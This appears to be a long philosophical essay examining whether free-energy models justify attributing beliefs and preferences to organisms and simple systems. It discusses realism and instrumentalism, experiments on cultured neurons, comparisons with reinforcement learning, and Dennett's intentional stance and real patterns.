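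Nor does the blanket favour the lizard over its surroundings. Friston and colleagues remark that one could swap the labels and tell the same story about external states tracking internal ones, so the weather has beliefs about the lizard's core. Friston's monograph also has blankets within blankets, with neurons inside brains and brains inside cities, each with its own inside and outside. One choice of boundary yields one density and one map, but there are many boundaries to choose from.

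Preferences are shared even more than beliefs are. The lizard and the weather both help produce the steady-state density of skin temperature, so it belongs to both. If frosts keep the skin cold on most mornings, cold skin is probable and so counts as preferred, but the density gives no reason to attribute that preference to the lizard rather than the frost.

The thermostat discussed earlier might have wanted the room at 20 °C or as far from 20 °C as possible. If the room is usually near 20 °C, the physical argument rules out the second possibility, because it equates what a system prefers with what is probable for it. But whether the two are the same is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks that Finn dislikes tokens and wins them by mistake will not change their mind on learning that he usually has plenty.

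The density also changes with the surroundings, so a broken window could turn a preference for 20 °C into one for 14 °C. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* classifies objects by the statistics of their blankets and acknowledges that the resulting types are specific to an environment. If the density defines preference, a lizard that lost its heat lamp would start to prefer cold, even if it basked again as soon as we put the lamp back.

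## Does idealization rule out realism about free-energy models?

In *Response to Karl Friston*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff compares the free energy principle with Galileo's "law of equal heights", which holds only under idealized conditions. Galileo argued that a ball released at the edge of a U-shaped track would climb to the same height on the other side, whatever the shape of the track. A real ball doesn't climb quite as high, because friction and air resistance use up some of its energy. Kirchhoff doesn't mean the comparison as a criticism, but other philosophers have taken the idealizations in free-energy models as a reason to treat the models only as tools.

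A literalist about Galileo's law would expect a real ball to reach exactly its starting height. A scientific realist holds that science aims to describe the world, including what nobody can observe, and that a good theory does so at least approximately. A realist about the law would say that a real ball trades height for speed and back again, with some losses the law leaves out. An instrumentalist would call the law a good tool if it predicts roughly where balls end up, whether or not it describes anything behind their motion.

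Literalism in this sense concerns how closely a model has to fit. Someone could reject it and still accept the literal reading of preferences, by holding that a lizard really prefers warmth and that "2.2 nats" only approximates the strength of that preference.

### The argument from distortion

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, reconstruct the case for instrumentalism roughly as follows:

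1. Scientific models distort the systems they describe, through idealization and approximation.
2. Realism requires models to describe those systems in a way that is literally true.
3. Realism about these models is therefore false.

They find versions of this argument in several papers, including van Es and Hipólito's *Free-Energy Principle, Computationalism and Realism* (2020). That paper asks whether the statistical models are scientists' tools or whether the systems literally implement and use them, and concludes that realism is unwarranted and incoherent.

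Kirchhoff and colleagues reject the second premise, and call the inference from "not literally true" to instrumentalism the literalist fallacy. Robertson and colleagues argue more briefly that the inference sets realists too strict a standard for how a model's mathematics must map onto its target. Physicists often distort a problem to make it solvable and put the missing details back later, a practice philosophers call Galilean idealization. A single free-energy model of the brain might also refer both to neurons and reflex arcs, which exist, and to variational free energy, which Kirchhoff and colleagues class with frictionless planes. They respond in the same way to critics who accept Markov blankets as statistical tools ("Pearl blankets") but not as real boundaries ("Friston blankets"), arguing that a blanket could represent a boundary indirectly without being one.

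This reply defeats the argument as stated. If distortion were enough to refute realism, nobody could be a realist about Galileo's ball. But van Es has another argument, which the reply mostly doesn't address.

In his thesis, *Tools for Thought*, van Es (2021) complains that the literature slides from the model a scientist makes of an organism to a model the organism supposedly uses. He adds that if organisms have models in this sense, so does far too much else. The mathematics shows only that the states inside a system covary with the states outside it, as a lizard's core temperature does with the weather. Neither covariation nor a useful fit is enough for representation. When someone opens a door, their hand fits the shape of the knob but doesn't represent it. If "model" and "inference" both mean covariation, then saying that a lizard uses its model to infer the weather amounts to saying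 that it uses its covariation with the weather to covary with the weather.

A realist could answer that these models predict behaviour because organisms really use them, but Van Es points out that we also predict the weather with models without concluding that the weather uses them.

Van Es is nevertheless a realist about the covariation. Kirchhoff and colleagues quote and agree with his view that a generative model is a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations. So the two sides accept much the same facts about the lizard, and disagree about whether accepting them makes someone a realist about the model. Accepting this kind of realism therefore does little to settle whether the lizard has preferences.

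### From permission to evidence

Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude only that realism is "live and tenable". They are right not to claim more, because showing that an idealized model could be approximately true doesn't show that it is.

The Carnot engine, one of their own examples, illustrates the difference. It is an ideal heat engine that no real engine can match. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that its efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it works between. Physicists still accept this result, although Carnot reached it while wrongly treating heat as an indestructible fluid. Each part of a model therefore needs its own evidence, since the idealization didn't count against Carnot's theory and the theory's success didn't show that the fluid existed.

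For Galileo's ball, we can get that evidence by reducing the distortion. If the ball loses a tenth of its energy to friction on each crossing, it climbs to 90% of its starting height. If we polish the track until the ball loses only a hundredth, it climbs to 99%. The closer the track is to the model's frictionless one, the closer the ball comes to the height the model predicts.

Free-energy modellers can sometimes do something similar. For example, many of their models assume that a system's long-run averages settle to fixed values. Kirchhoff and colleagues defend this as an approximation, since human body temperature keeps returning to about 36.5 °C. A modeller could relax the assumption by letting the average drift as a person ages, and check whether the predictions improve.

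Such refinements bring a model closer to the statistics of the body, but they don't turn covariation into belief. A reader commenting on *Response to Karl Friston* objects to the comparison with Galileo on these grounds. Friction is a physical property, so a description of the ball that omits it is still a physical description. Inference is a semantic notion, so describing neural activity as inference adds something of a different kind. The reader also claims that nothing could bridge this gap, which is more than the objection needs. Some philosophers think representation is just reliable tracking of the right sort. If they are right, the gap can be bridged, but showing this requires an argument about representation, which a defence of idealization doesn't provide.

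Kirchhoff and colleagues offer two considerations that might support realism. One is that the scientist's model is similar to the brain. They accept that everything is similar to everything else in some respect, so a claim of similarity has to specify which respects matter. They specify that both the model and the brain keep the entropy of their states low, which roughly means that those states stay within a narrow range. But a room with a broken window also does this if its temperature stays around 14 °C all night.

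The other comes from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who holds that a system literally performs approximate inference if its states approach those it would have if it were computing exact inference, even if it never calculates with probabilities. This gives the literal reading a definite meaning. But a mercury thermometer also seems to qualify, because its column approaches the height that an exact calculation of the air temperature would give. The definition also applies only to beliefs, because it doesn't mention what a system prefers.

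### Mathematics without a target

Andrews (2021) argues in *The math is not the territory* that it is a mistake to ask whether the free energy principle is true. On this account, a scientific model combines a structure, such as a set of equations, with a construal, which specifies what the equations are about. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions that catalyse themselves. In 1926 Vito Volterra used formally equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had flourished when the First World War nearly stopped fishing there. The structure was the same, but Lotka's variables stood for concentrations and Volterra's for populations. Counting fish could show that Volterra was wrong about the Adriatic without affecting Lotka's chemistry.

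For Andrews, the free energy principle is a structure without a construal. It has no target and no content, so it is a category error to demand that it be falsifiable or biologically realistic. Only the models that researchers build with it can be true or false, and we have to assess them one by one. Andrews also warns against mistaking a modelling choice for a discovery. Once we decide to describe organisms in this framework, every organism we describe will "entail a generative model", so we learn nothing new about organisms from finding that they do.

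Kirchhoff and colleagues reply that the principle does have a target, though a very general one. They compare it to a model of sexual reproduction that isn't about wombats or any other particular species. The disagreement is partly about what to call "the free energy principle". On either usage, a claim about lizards needs a model of lizards, with evidence to support it.

Andrews' distinction also counts against part of van Es's case. Van Es argues that whatever organisms have cannot be models, because scientific models either represent their targets or depend on the social practice of modelling, and an organism's covariation with its surroundings does neither. Andrews objects that a generative model is just a joint probability distribution, so there is no reason to expect one in an organism to meet the conditions for a scientist's model. This reply allows organisms to have models, but only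 in a much weaker sense of the word.

### Is the tool useful?

Instrumentalism can seem safer than realism because it claims less. Van Es and Hipólito describe it as safer but still explanatorily powerful. In *Free-energy pragmatics* (Hipólito and van Es, 2022), they go further and reject the aim of an objective account of what exists, in favour of a pragmatic instrumentalism.

Colombo (2022) argues in *Nothing but a useful tool?: (F)utility and the free-energy principle* that instrumentalism is more contentious than it seems. The claim that a model is useful needs evidence as much as the claim that it is true.

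The evidence has to be comparative. Suppose a free-energy model with ten adjustable parameters predicts which rock a lizard will choose 85% of the time, and the rule "it goes to the warmest rock in sight" does equally well. An instrumentalist then has no reason to use the model for this purpose, although it might still be useful for another, such as predicting when the lizard will stop to look around. Similarly, the active inference version of the steam governor discussed earlier predicted the same motion as the engineer's equation and took more work to set up. A realist, unlike an instrumentalist, could still defend a clumsy model on the ground that it is true.

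### The map and the territory

Critics often accuse free-energy theorists of mistaking the map for the territory, that is, of confusing their model with the system it describes. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that their mathematics distinguishes two models. The scientist's model is a joint probability distribution over everything inside the system, outside it and on the blanket between them. The system's own model is a mapping from its internal states to probabilities for external ones. In the lizard's case, the scientist's model covers the weather, skin, legs and core together, while the lizard's own model maps a core half a degree warmer than usual to air about two degrees warmer. They therefore describe the free-energy principle as a map of whatever in the territory itself acts like a map.

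This answers the charge that the theory mixes up two models, but it is less clear how substantive the second model is. Ramstead and colleagues say that they need not assume the system literally performs inference, because they are giving an "as if" description. They also say that any system that estimates statistics holds probabilistic beliefs, and that this is mathematically indisputable. Both statements can be true because Ramstead and colleagues use "belief" in a very thin sense, and they suggest that "estimator" might be a better word. Van Es could accept that the lizard's core estimates the weather in this sense, since he already accepts that the two covary.

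Ramstead and colleagues' other argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to adopt the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the few facts we know about a system, so that we assume nothing further. They argue that free-energy models are equivalent to models built this way, and are therefore the best possible given what the modeller knows.

The qualification matters because a maximum-entropy distribution can make the best use of our information and still be wrong about the animal. Suppose a lizard spends half its time in a burrow at 30 °C and half on a rock at 34 °C, and hurries between them. Its temperature averages 32 °C with a standard deviation of two degrees, but the lizard is hardly ever at 32 °C. If we know only the average and standard deviation, the maximum-entropy distribution is a bell curve centred on 32 °C. If we read that curve as a preference,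 we will wrongly conclude that the lizard prefers 32 °C to 30 °C by half a nat.

Ramstead and colleagues accept that optimal inference from inadequate information can give wrong results, and that the outcome of any real application depends mostly on the choice of generative model. They also agree that a modeller can commit the map–territory fallacy by mistaking a model inferred from limited evidence for the true one, but they deny that using the framework automatically involves this fallacy.

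*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that the accusation is a general criticism of scientific modelling. That is fair, but free-energy models carry a special risk. An astronomer who writes down equations for a planet is unlikely to suppose that the planet has equations of its own, whereas the corresponding mistake is much easier to make after writing down a probability distribution for a lizard and calling part of it the lizard's beliefs.

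### "As if" at a suitable scale

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Kirchhoff argues that we can explain the brain in terms of generative models and probabilistic inference only by idealizing it. Friston responds with an old joke about a physicist whose solution to a dairy farm's problems works only for spherical cows in a vacuum. He asks whether his own theory contains such idealizations, and answers yes and no.

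The "no" depends on scale. Friston uses "as if" to mean an exact equivalence, and his example is that astronomers can treat the moon as a sphere. Anyone planning to land there, however, needs to know about the craters. Physicists have methods for moving from a fine description to a coarser one, which sometimes has the same form. Friston claims that at a suitable scale, such as that of large populations of neurons, we can likewise describe the brain's dynamics exactly as inference. The "yes" concerns further simplifications, such as assuming that beliefs have the shape of a bell curve. Predictive coding, a popular theory of perception, follows only once modellers add several such simplifications.

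Kirchhoff accepts that the description is exact at a suitable scale, but only in a "theoretical vacuum". The example of the moon narrowly supports him, because the moon's departure from a perfect sphere changes the pull between it and the Earth by about one part in a hundred million, which is negligible for most purposes but not zero. The two views are compatible, since Friston is comparing two descriptions of an idealized system, which can match exactly, while Kirchhoff is comparing the idealized system with a real one.

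Friston says that the equivalence between the brain's mechanics and inference "licences" a teleological interpretation of the brain, one in terms of purposes. But the same equivalence also lets us redescribe the inference as mechanics, and the equations give no reason to prefer either description.

When a ray of light passes from air into water, for example, it bends so that it gets from one point to the other in the least time. A lifeguard who runs along the beach and then swims to someone in trouble will follow the same rule if they choose the fastest route. In both cases, the ratio of the sines of the two angles equals the ratio of the two speeds. Yet we describe only the lifeguard as trying to arrive quickly.

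The difference comes from facts outside the equation. The lifeguard will turn back if the swimmer waves that nothing is wrong, and will take a slow route after misjudging the current. The light does nothing comparable. To favour an inferential description of the brain over a mechanical one, we need facts of this kind, or evidence that the inferential description predicts behaviour in new conditions where we would have to rebuild the mechanical one. (Later sections take up such tests, and the view that a pattern in behaviour can be real even if a lower-level description also exists.)

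### From free energy to preferences

Even if the realists are right that the lizard has a real boundary, that its core temperature tracks the weather, and that its states have roughly the distribution the model gives them, it doesn't follow that the lizard prefers the more probable states. That requires a further step, from what is probable for a system to what is good from that system's point of view.

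Andrews makes light of this step, comparing a system's preference for its most probable states to a cat's liking for laptops, or to the way "a ball likes to roll downhill". These comparisons differ, because our evidence that a cat likes laptops includes more than where it usually sits. We can be realists about the ball, the hill and the rolling without thinking that the ball likes anything.

Colombo, in *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free energy principle*, objects to a similar step in work on culture, which equates an outcome's utility or adaptive value with its probability. Following a social norm would then always be adaptive, but many norms are plainly harmful. The same problem arises for preferences. Someone who pays for a ruinous wedding because everyone in their town does may wish the custom had never existed. An observer could assign the expense the correct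 probability and still be wrong about what the person wanted.

The step is smaller when the preference is a target in a planning model, since a target can differ from what usually happens. Idealization doesn't rule out realism here either. The lizard's preference for warmth might be only roughly 2.2 nats, just as a real ball only roughly regains its height. But we can measure the ball's height without using Galileo's law. A realist about the lizard's preference still has to identify something in the lizard, or in what it would do, that the 2.2 nats approximates.

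## Can a free-energy attribution be tested by experiment?

An experiment might find something in the lizard that the 2.2 nats approximates, but it would test a specific generative model, not the free energy principle itself. Friston and colleagues accept that the principle is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. A process theory is an account of how a given brain or cell minimizes free energy, and active inference is the best-known example.

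At a precision of 1, for example, the planning model from the first section predicts that the lizard will choose the warm rock over the burrow about 625 times in 1,000, give or take 15. If the lizard chooses the rock only 500 times, that model is wrong. This result would not refute the free-energy principle, and neither would 900 visits or none, because some other generative model would fit.

We can still check whether a conclusion follows from the principle. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes suggests imagining the simplest thing that keeps itself intact without doing what the principle supposedly implies. An organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have nothing to learn about them, so the principle can't imply that organisms learn about their surroundings. The claim that a particular organism does so is a further hypothesis, which could be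 false.

### From firing rates to free energy

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) give a process theory for a class of simple neural networks. Each network has a middle layer, whose neurons influence one another, and an output layer, which determines the network's actions. Each model neuron is described by its firing rate. Isomura and colleagues assume that firing rates and synaptic strengths both change to reduce a single shared loss function. They also assume that each neuron settles at a rate given by an S-shaped function of its total input, and that a chemical modulator can alter, after a delay, how synapses change.

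A single neuron is enough to show how the cost becomes a free energy. Let x be its firing rate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its input o is 1 when the lizard's skin is warm and 0 when it is cool, w is the strength of the synapse, and h is a term for the firing threshold, with a higher h making the neuron fire more easily. The firing rate changes in proportion to

−ln[x/(1 − x)] + wo + h

Integrating this over x and reversing the sign gives a cost that the neuron's activity always reduces:

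L = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x(wo + h)

Now suppose that x is also the probability the lizard gives to sun. Its variational free energy is

F = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x(log likelihood ratio + log prior odds) + a term without x

Warm skin is four times as probable under sun as under cloud, so its log likelihood ratio is ln 4. The ratio for cool skin is −ln 4. The two expressions match if w is 2 ln 4 and h is −ln 4 plus the log prior odds of sun. The synapse then corresponds to how reliably skin temperature indicates the weather, and the adjustable part of the threshold corresponds to the prior. With even prior odds, the neuron fires at 0.8 when the skin is warm, which is the probability of sun given by Bayes' rule. If we raise h by ln 4, equivalent to a prior of 0.8 for sun, the neuron fires at 0.94 when the skin is warm and 0.5 when it is cool.

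For the full network, the match is exact apart from a remainder that becomes negligible over time. The modulator corresponds to a measure of risk. Synapses between neurons that fire together strengthen when the modulator is low and weaken when it is high. Isomura and colleagues say the agent's prior preference is implicit in the risk function, which can be arbitrary. Their theory therefore locates prior beliefs in the firing thresholds, but the network's preferences depend on what the modulator tracks.

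No experiment could refute this algebra, but one could refute the assumption that neural firing and synaptic change share a single cost function, since the two processes might have been unrelated. If we work out the cost function from how neurons fire, we can use it to predict how their synapses will change over the following hours, and real synapses might change differently.

### Rat neurons in a dish

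In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) tested this with cortical cells from rat embryos, grown over an array of 64 electrodes. They used a simpler network model with one layer and no actions. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered pulses that depended on these sources. Half of the 32 followed source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 with probability 0.25, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles telling apart two voices picked up by many microphones. Each session had 256 one-second steps followed by a rest, and the cultures went through 100 sessions in about 14 hours.

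In 30 experiments on 21 untreated cultures, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. The paper calls them "source 1-preferring" and "source 2-preferring", but these terms refer to what makes the neurons fire, not to prior preferences. In nine further experiments, a drug that blocks a type of receptor involved in synaptic change reduced this specialization.

In the main test, the researchers estimated the thresholds and initial synaptic strengths from the first ten sessions, then ran the equations forward to session 100 using the stimuli but no further recordings. The error in the predicted strengths stayed below 4%, and they report predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100.

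The researchers also changed the cultures' excitability. Bicuculline, which blocks inhibition, raised the average response from 3.0 to 3.7 spikes per stimulus in six cultures, and diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, lowered it to 2.3 in seven. If thresholds encode the prior, an over-excitable culture should behave as if the sources were usually on, and an under-excitable one as if they were usually off. In simulations, changing the prior for "on" from the correct 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 disrupted learning, and both drugs disrupted learning in the cultures.

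These hypotheses could have failed. The synapses might have changed in a direction that increased the calculated free energy, which would have counted against a shared cost. Bicuculline might have helped the neurons to specialize, which would have counted against the claim that thresholds encode priors. Neither result would have refuted the free-energy principle, which Isomura and colleagues concede can arguably describe any biological data. They therefore rely on prediction and don't count the existence of a matching generative model as evidence.

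The 4% error is hard to judge without a cruder forecast to compare it with. It is the squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 1. If a strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, a forecast of no change would have an error of only 2.8% on this measure. The paper's main text gives no such baseline. The researchers also calculated the "observed" strengths from the neurons' responses, using a formula taken from the model, rather than measuring the synapses.

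The predicted responses avoid that problem, but every session repeated the same sequence of stimuli, so the model was never tested on a new sequence. Most of the untreated recordings also came from an earlier study, so although the model predicted later sessions from earlier ones, some of the data it predicted had already been collected. And any theory that says learning needs a balance of excitation and inhibition would predict the drug result. A sharper test would use the measured change in each culture's threshold to predict how badly that culture learns.

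A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), calls the study the most direct evidence yet that cultured networks perform variational Bayesian inference. That may well be right, but the evidence concerns beliefs rather than preferences, because the cultures couldn't affect their own input and so had no way to pursue one outcome over another.

### Neurons that play Pong

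Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of mouse cortical cells, and of human neurons made from stem cells, to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same burst at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses at 5 Hz, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

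The average number of hits per rally rose from the first five minutes of a session to the last fifteen, both for mouse cultures (t = 6.15, 101 sessions) and for human cultures (t = 10.44, 138 sessions). If these tests paired the two parts of each session, the improvements were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. The average did not rise in 80 sessions with cell-free arrays, 42 in which cultures moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, or 38 in which random noise moved the paddle.

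The t values may overstate the evidence, because the sessions came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures, and sessions with the same culture are not independent. The human cultures played worse than the cell-free arrays at first, so part of their improvement was catching up, although they outperformed every control group later in the session. The cultures also did not reliably retain what they had learned from one session to the next.

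In a second experiment with 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the usual noise, some received silence, and for others the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures that received noise improved over time (t = 7.48), though those that received silence ended up doing better than those whose game continued.

So feedback made a difference, but it is less clear that predictability did. The burst and the noise also differed in frequency and duration. Kagan and colleagues mention that the burst might stabilize the connections that had just produced a hit, while the noise disrupts those that had produced a miss. That explanation needs only ordinary synaptic plasticity. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could deliver the same number of pulses at the same strength and over the same time after hits and misses, and vary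 only whether their pattern is predictable.

The researchers did not fit a generative model, so they could not calculate the cultures' variational free energy. As a stand-in for average surprise, they measured the entropy of the neurons' firing (how varied and unpredictable it was). This entropy rose after the noise, as they had predicted. But relative to the amount of firing, it was even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less. They reply that the entropy of a culture's activity need not match that of its input, and that the ball's random restart makes even a miss followed by silence unpredictable. This is a fair reply, but it means the quantity they measured does not explain which cultures learned. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

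The prediction also assumes that the cultures prefer predictable input. The reply to the dark room objection applies here too, because a culture with a strong prior for noise would minimize its surprisal by missing the ball. The experiment therefore tested a specific hypothesis about what these cultures prefer. If they had learned to miss, a theorist could have explained the result by assigning them a prior for noise.

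Much of the public dispute was about words. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) criticized the claims that the cultures were intelligent and sentient. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical and deliberately modest sense, as the free-energy literature uses "surprise" and "belief". They proposed that future papers include glossaries. Glossaries would prevent some misunderstandings but wouldn't explain why the paddle hit the ball more often.

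### Does a rival model predict better?

Byrnes supports his preference for treating thermostats as plain feedback controllers with a quiz. He asks what happens if the mechanism sticks a little, if the heater can come on only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater and both have to call for heat. Suppose those two are set to 20 and 22 °C. It is easy to see that the heater will run only below 20 °C if you think of them as feedback controllers, but if you think of them as active inference agents, you have to work out what the pair jointly "predicts". Byrnes bets that even experts would do this by thinking about the controllers first.

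The quiz measures effort rather than accuracy, because a correct active inference calculation would give the same temperatures. Its result counts against the instrumental reading more than the literal one, as does the extra work of modelling the steam governor with active inference.

Byrnes makes the same point about a lizard whose brain learns from rewards, where warmth is rewarding when the lizard is cold and unpleasant when it is hot. He thinks calling the lizard a reinforcement learner is clearer than saying that it predicts a constant body temperature. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) objects that we can't assume the lizard uses either algorithm, and that finding out which one better predicts its behaviour is ordinary scientific work. It also argues that control theory gives an incomplete picture of grown or trained systems such as brains.

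But the reply then recommends active inference because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. This generality counts against it when the two are compared on their predictions. A model that includes its rival as a limiting case can also fit the rival's data, so statisticians penalize flexibility. For example, the Bayesian information criterion, on which lower scores are better, adds the logarithm of the number of observations for each free parameter and subtracts twice the log-likelihood of the best fit.

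*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) uses this criterion to compare active inference with two kinds of reinforcement learning as models of people's choices. The active inference model has five free parameters and the simplest learner has two. If someone makes 200 choices, the three extra parameters add a penalty of 15.9 points. To equal the simplest learner's score, the active inference model must then give those choices about 2,800 times the probability that the simplest learner gives them.

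Even if active inference clearly fits people's choices better than the two reinforcement learners, a reinforcement learner with a bonus for new information might do just as well. Two of the active inference model's five parameters control how much a person wants to reduce different kinds of uncertainty, whereas neither reinforcement learner has a parameter for curiosity, so active inference has an advantage if people explore. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* reports that some researchers doubt whether active inference makes predictions that differ enough from those of other theories. A result for the whole group can also hide differences between people, which is why *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* estimates what proportion of participants each model fits best.

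Active inference models can fail to fit an agent's behaviour. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* simulated two agents that learn the value of each action from its rewards. One usually picks the action with the highest learned value but sometimes picks at random, and the other is more likely to pick an action the higher its learned value. None of the paper's active inference models fitted either agent well. This is compatible with the claim that one can rewrite any reinforcement learner in active inference terms, because the rewriting allows whatever preferences are needed, while these models had a fixed form.

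*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the Pong cultures with deep reinforcement learning algorithms to see which learn from less experience. This comparison doesn't test the free-energy attribution, because a culture could learn faster than an algorithm and still learn from rewards.

To test a preference, we need situations in which rival explanations predict different behavior. Suppose a lizard has learned that a certain rock is warm, but has only ever been cold when learning this. We first release it when it is too hot. Later we let it choose between two equally warm lookouts, only one of which reveals whether a distant patch is sunny or shaded, when both are equally likely.

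| Model of the lizard | Heads for the warm rock when too hot | Chooses the useful lookout |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback controller | No | 50% |
| Reinforcement learner that stores one value per place | Yes, at first | 50% |
| Active inference agent that prefers a normal body temperature (precision 1) | No | 67% |

If the lizard avoided the rock and chose the useful lookout 134 times out of 200, the result would count against the first two models. Their defenders could add a bonus for information, but they would have to fix its size before the next experiment, just as the active inference modeller would have to keep the same preference and precision. Neither experiment with cultured neurons included such a comparison between models.

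## Are preferences real patterns in behaviour?

We usually take successful predictions as evidence that a system has certain beliefs and preferences. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a system has them if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and that there is nothing more to having them. On this view, a free-energy attribution could be true of a lizard even if nothing in its brain resembled a probability distribution.

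### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of its material. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. For example, we can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act on them.

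The word "ought" limits which beliefs and desires we may attribute. By default, we assume that a system believes the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn, and that it wants basic things such as food and comfort. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, so we can't start by supposing that a lizard believes it is doomed unless it does exactly what it does.

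The intentional stance often makes prediction much easier. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman takes a call from someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle could predict the same thing, but would have to calculate many other details, such as how the car would brake at a junction five miles away.

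Dennett also raises the triviality charge against himself. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but if that is enough to make it a believer, then everything else is one too. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and tailored its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power.

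### Patterns with exceptions

To apply this reply to less obvious cases, we need a way to measure what a description adds. Dennett (1991) suggests one in *Real Patterns*, using pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits and works for any picture. Some pictures also have a shorter description, such as "ten rows that alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, except for the following dots". Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

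The definition allows exceptions but counts the bits needed to record them. If a random quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, recording which ones takes about 730 bits, so the stripes still save about 170 bits, minus those needed to describe the stripes themselves. If half the dots are wrong, recording the exceptions takes 900 bits and the stripes save nothing, even if a program for drawing stripes produced the picture.

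Dennett then considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. We can predict every cell perfectly from the rule, but anyone who recognizes the chess player can guess its next move in their head, with some risk of error. So we could know the complete physics of a system and still not have discovered an intentional pattern in it.

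In this example, the saving is mostly in calculation. The starting grid and the rule already determine everything the computer will do, but the physical description takes a long time to use. Dennett's definition is about the length of a description, whereas many of his examples are about the effort of using one, and the shortest description can differ from the easiest to use.

### A thousand choices

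In an invented example, a researcher hides a cricket behind one of two stones, chosen at random, and records which stone a lizard goes to. She does this 1,000 times and wants to send the results to a colleague who already knows where the crickets were. Sending the lizard's choices one by one takes 1,000 bits.

She could instead write, "It seeks food and errs 5% of the time." Suppose this takes 100 bits to state. If the errors are random, the uncertainty that remains about each choice is

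−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits

so it takes about 286 bits to record where the errors occurred. The table compares this description with some others.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of choices | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "It seeks food and errs 5% of the time" | 100 | 286 | 386 |
| "It believes it must do exactly this" | over 1,000 | 0 | over 1,000 |
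| "It believes that nothing it does can succeed" | a few | 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| "It turns towards the stronger smell and errs 5% of the time" | 30 | 286 | 316 |

"It believes it must do exactly this" saves nothing, because the researcher has to list all 1,000 choices to explain what "this" is. The belief that nothing can succeed is short to state but compatible with any choice, so she still has to send the whole list. McGregor and colleagues used these two kinds of attribution in their universality theorems. "It seeks food" saves 614 bits for this lizard, but it would save nothing for a lizard that chose by tossing a coin. A form of description available for every system can therefore capture a real pattern in some systems and not in others.

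But being shorter than the list isn't enough to justify talk of beliefs. "It believes it is doomed unless it turns towards the stronger smell" would also be much shorter than the list, but only because it contains the smell rule. The belief just makes the description longer. We should therefore also compare an attribution with the best description that doesn't mention beliefs or preferences. The smell rule describes these 1,000 choices in 70 fewer bits than "it seeks food" does.

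More varied evidence could reverse the result. Suppose a fan disperses the smell and the lizard finds the crickets by sight, with the same error rate as before. The smell rule no longer helps predict its choices, so encoding each one takes a full bit, 0.714 bits more than under "it seeks food". After 99 such choices, the smell rule gives the longer total description. We could add rules for sight, sound and memory, but at 30 bits each, the four rules would take 120 bits, more than the 100 bits for "it seeks food".

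*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar point about unity. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input, and a single physiological mechanism is unlikely to cover exactly those cases. One mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so attributing a goal to the thermostat unifies nothing further.

The steady-state density of the particle on a spring counts as a real pattern by the same test, because it shortens a record of the particle's positions. Calling the density a preference doesn't shorten the record any further. The spring equation does, because it uses the order of the readings, which the density leaves out. If the strength of the pull is 1 and we take a reading every tenth of a unit of time, the equation saves a further 1.2 bits per reading by predicting that the particle will still be close to its last position.

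### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turn this kind of comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. In the general version of their method, each extra bit in a description halves its prior probability, and Bayes' rule then updates that probability according to how well the description predicts the system's behaviour.

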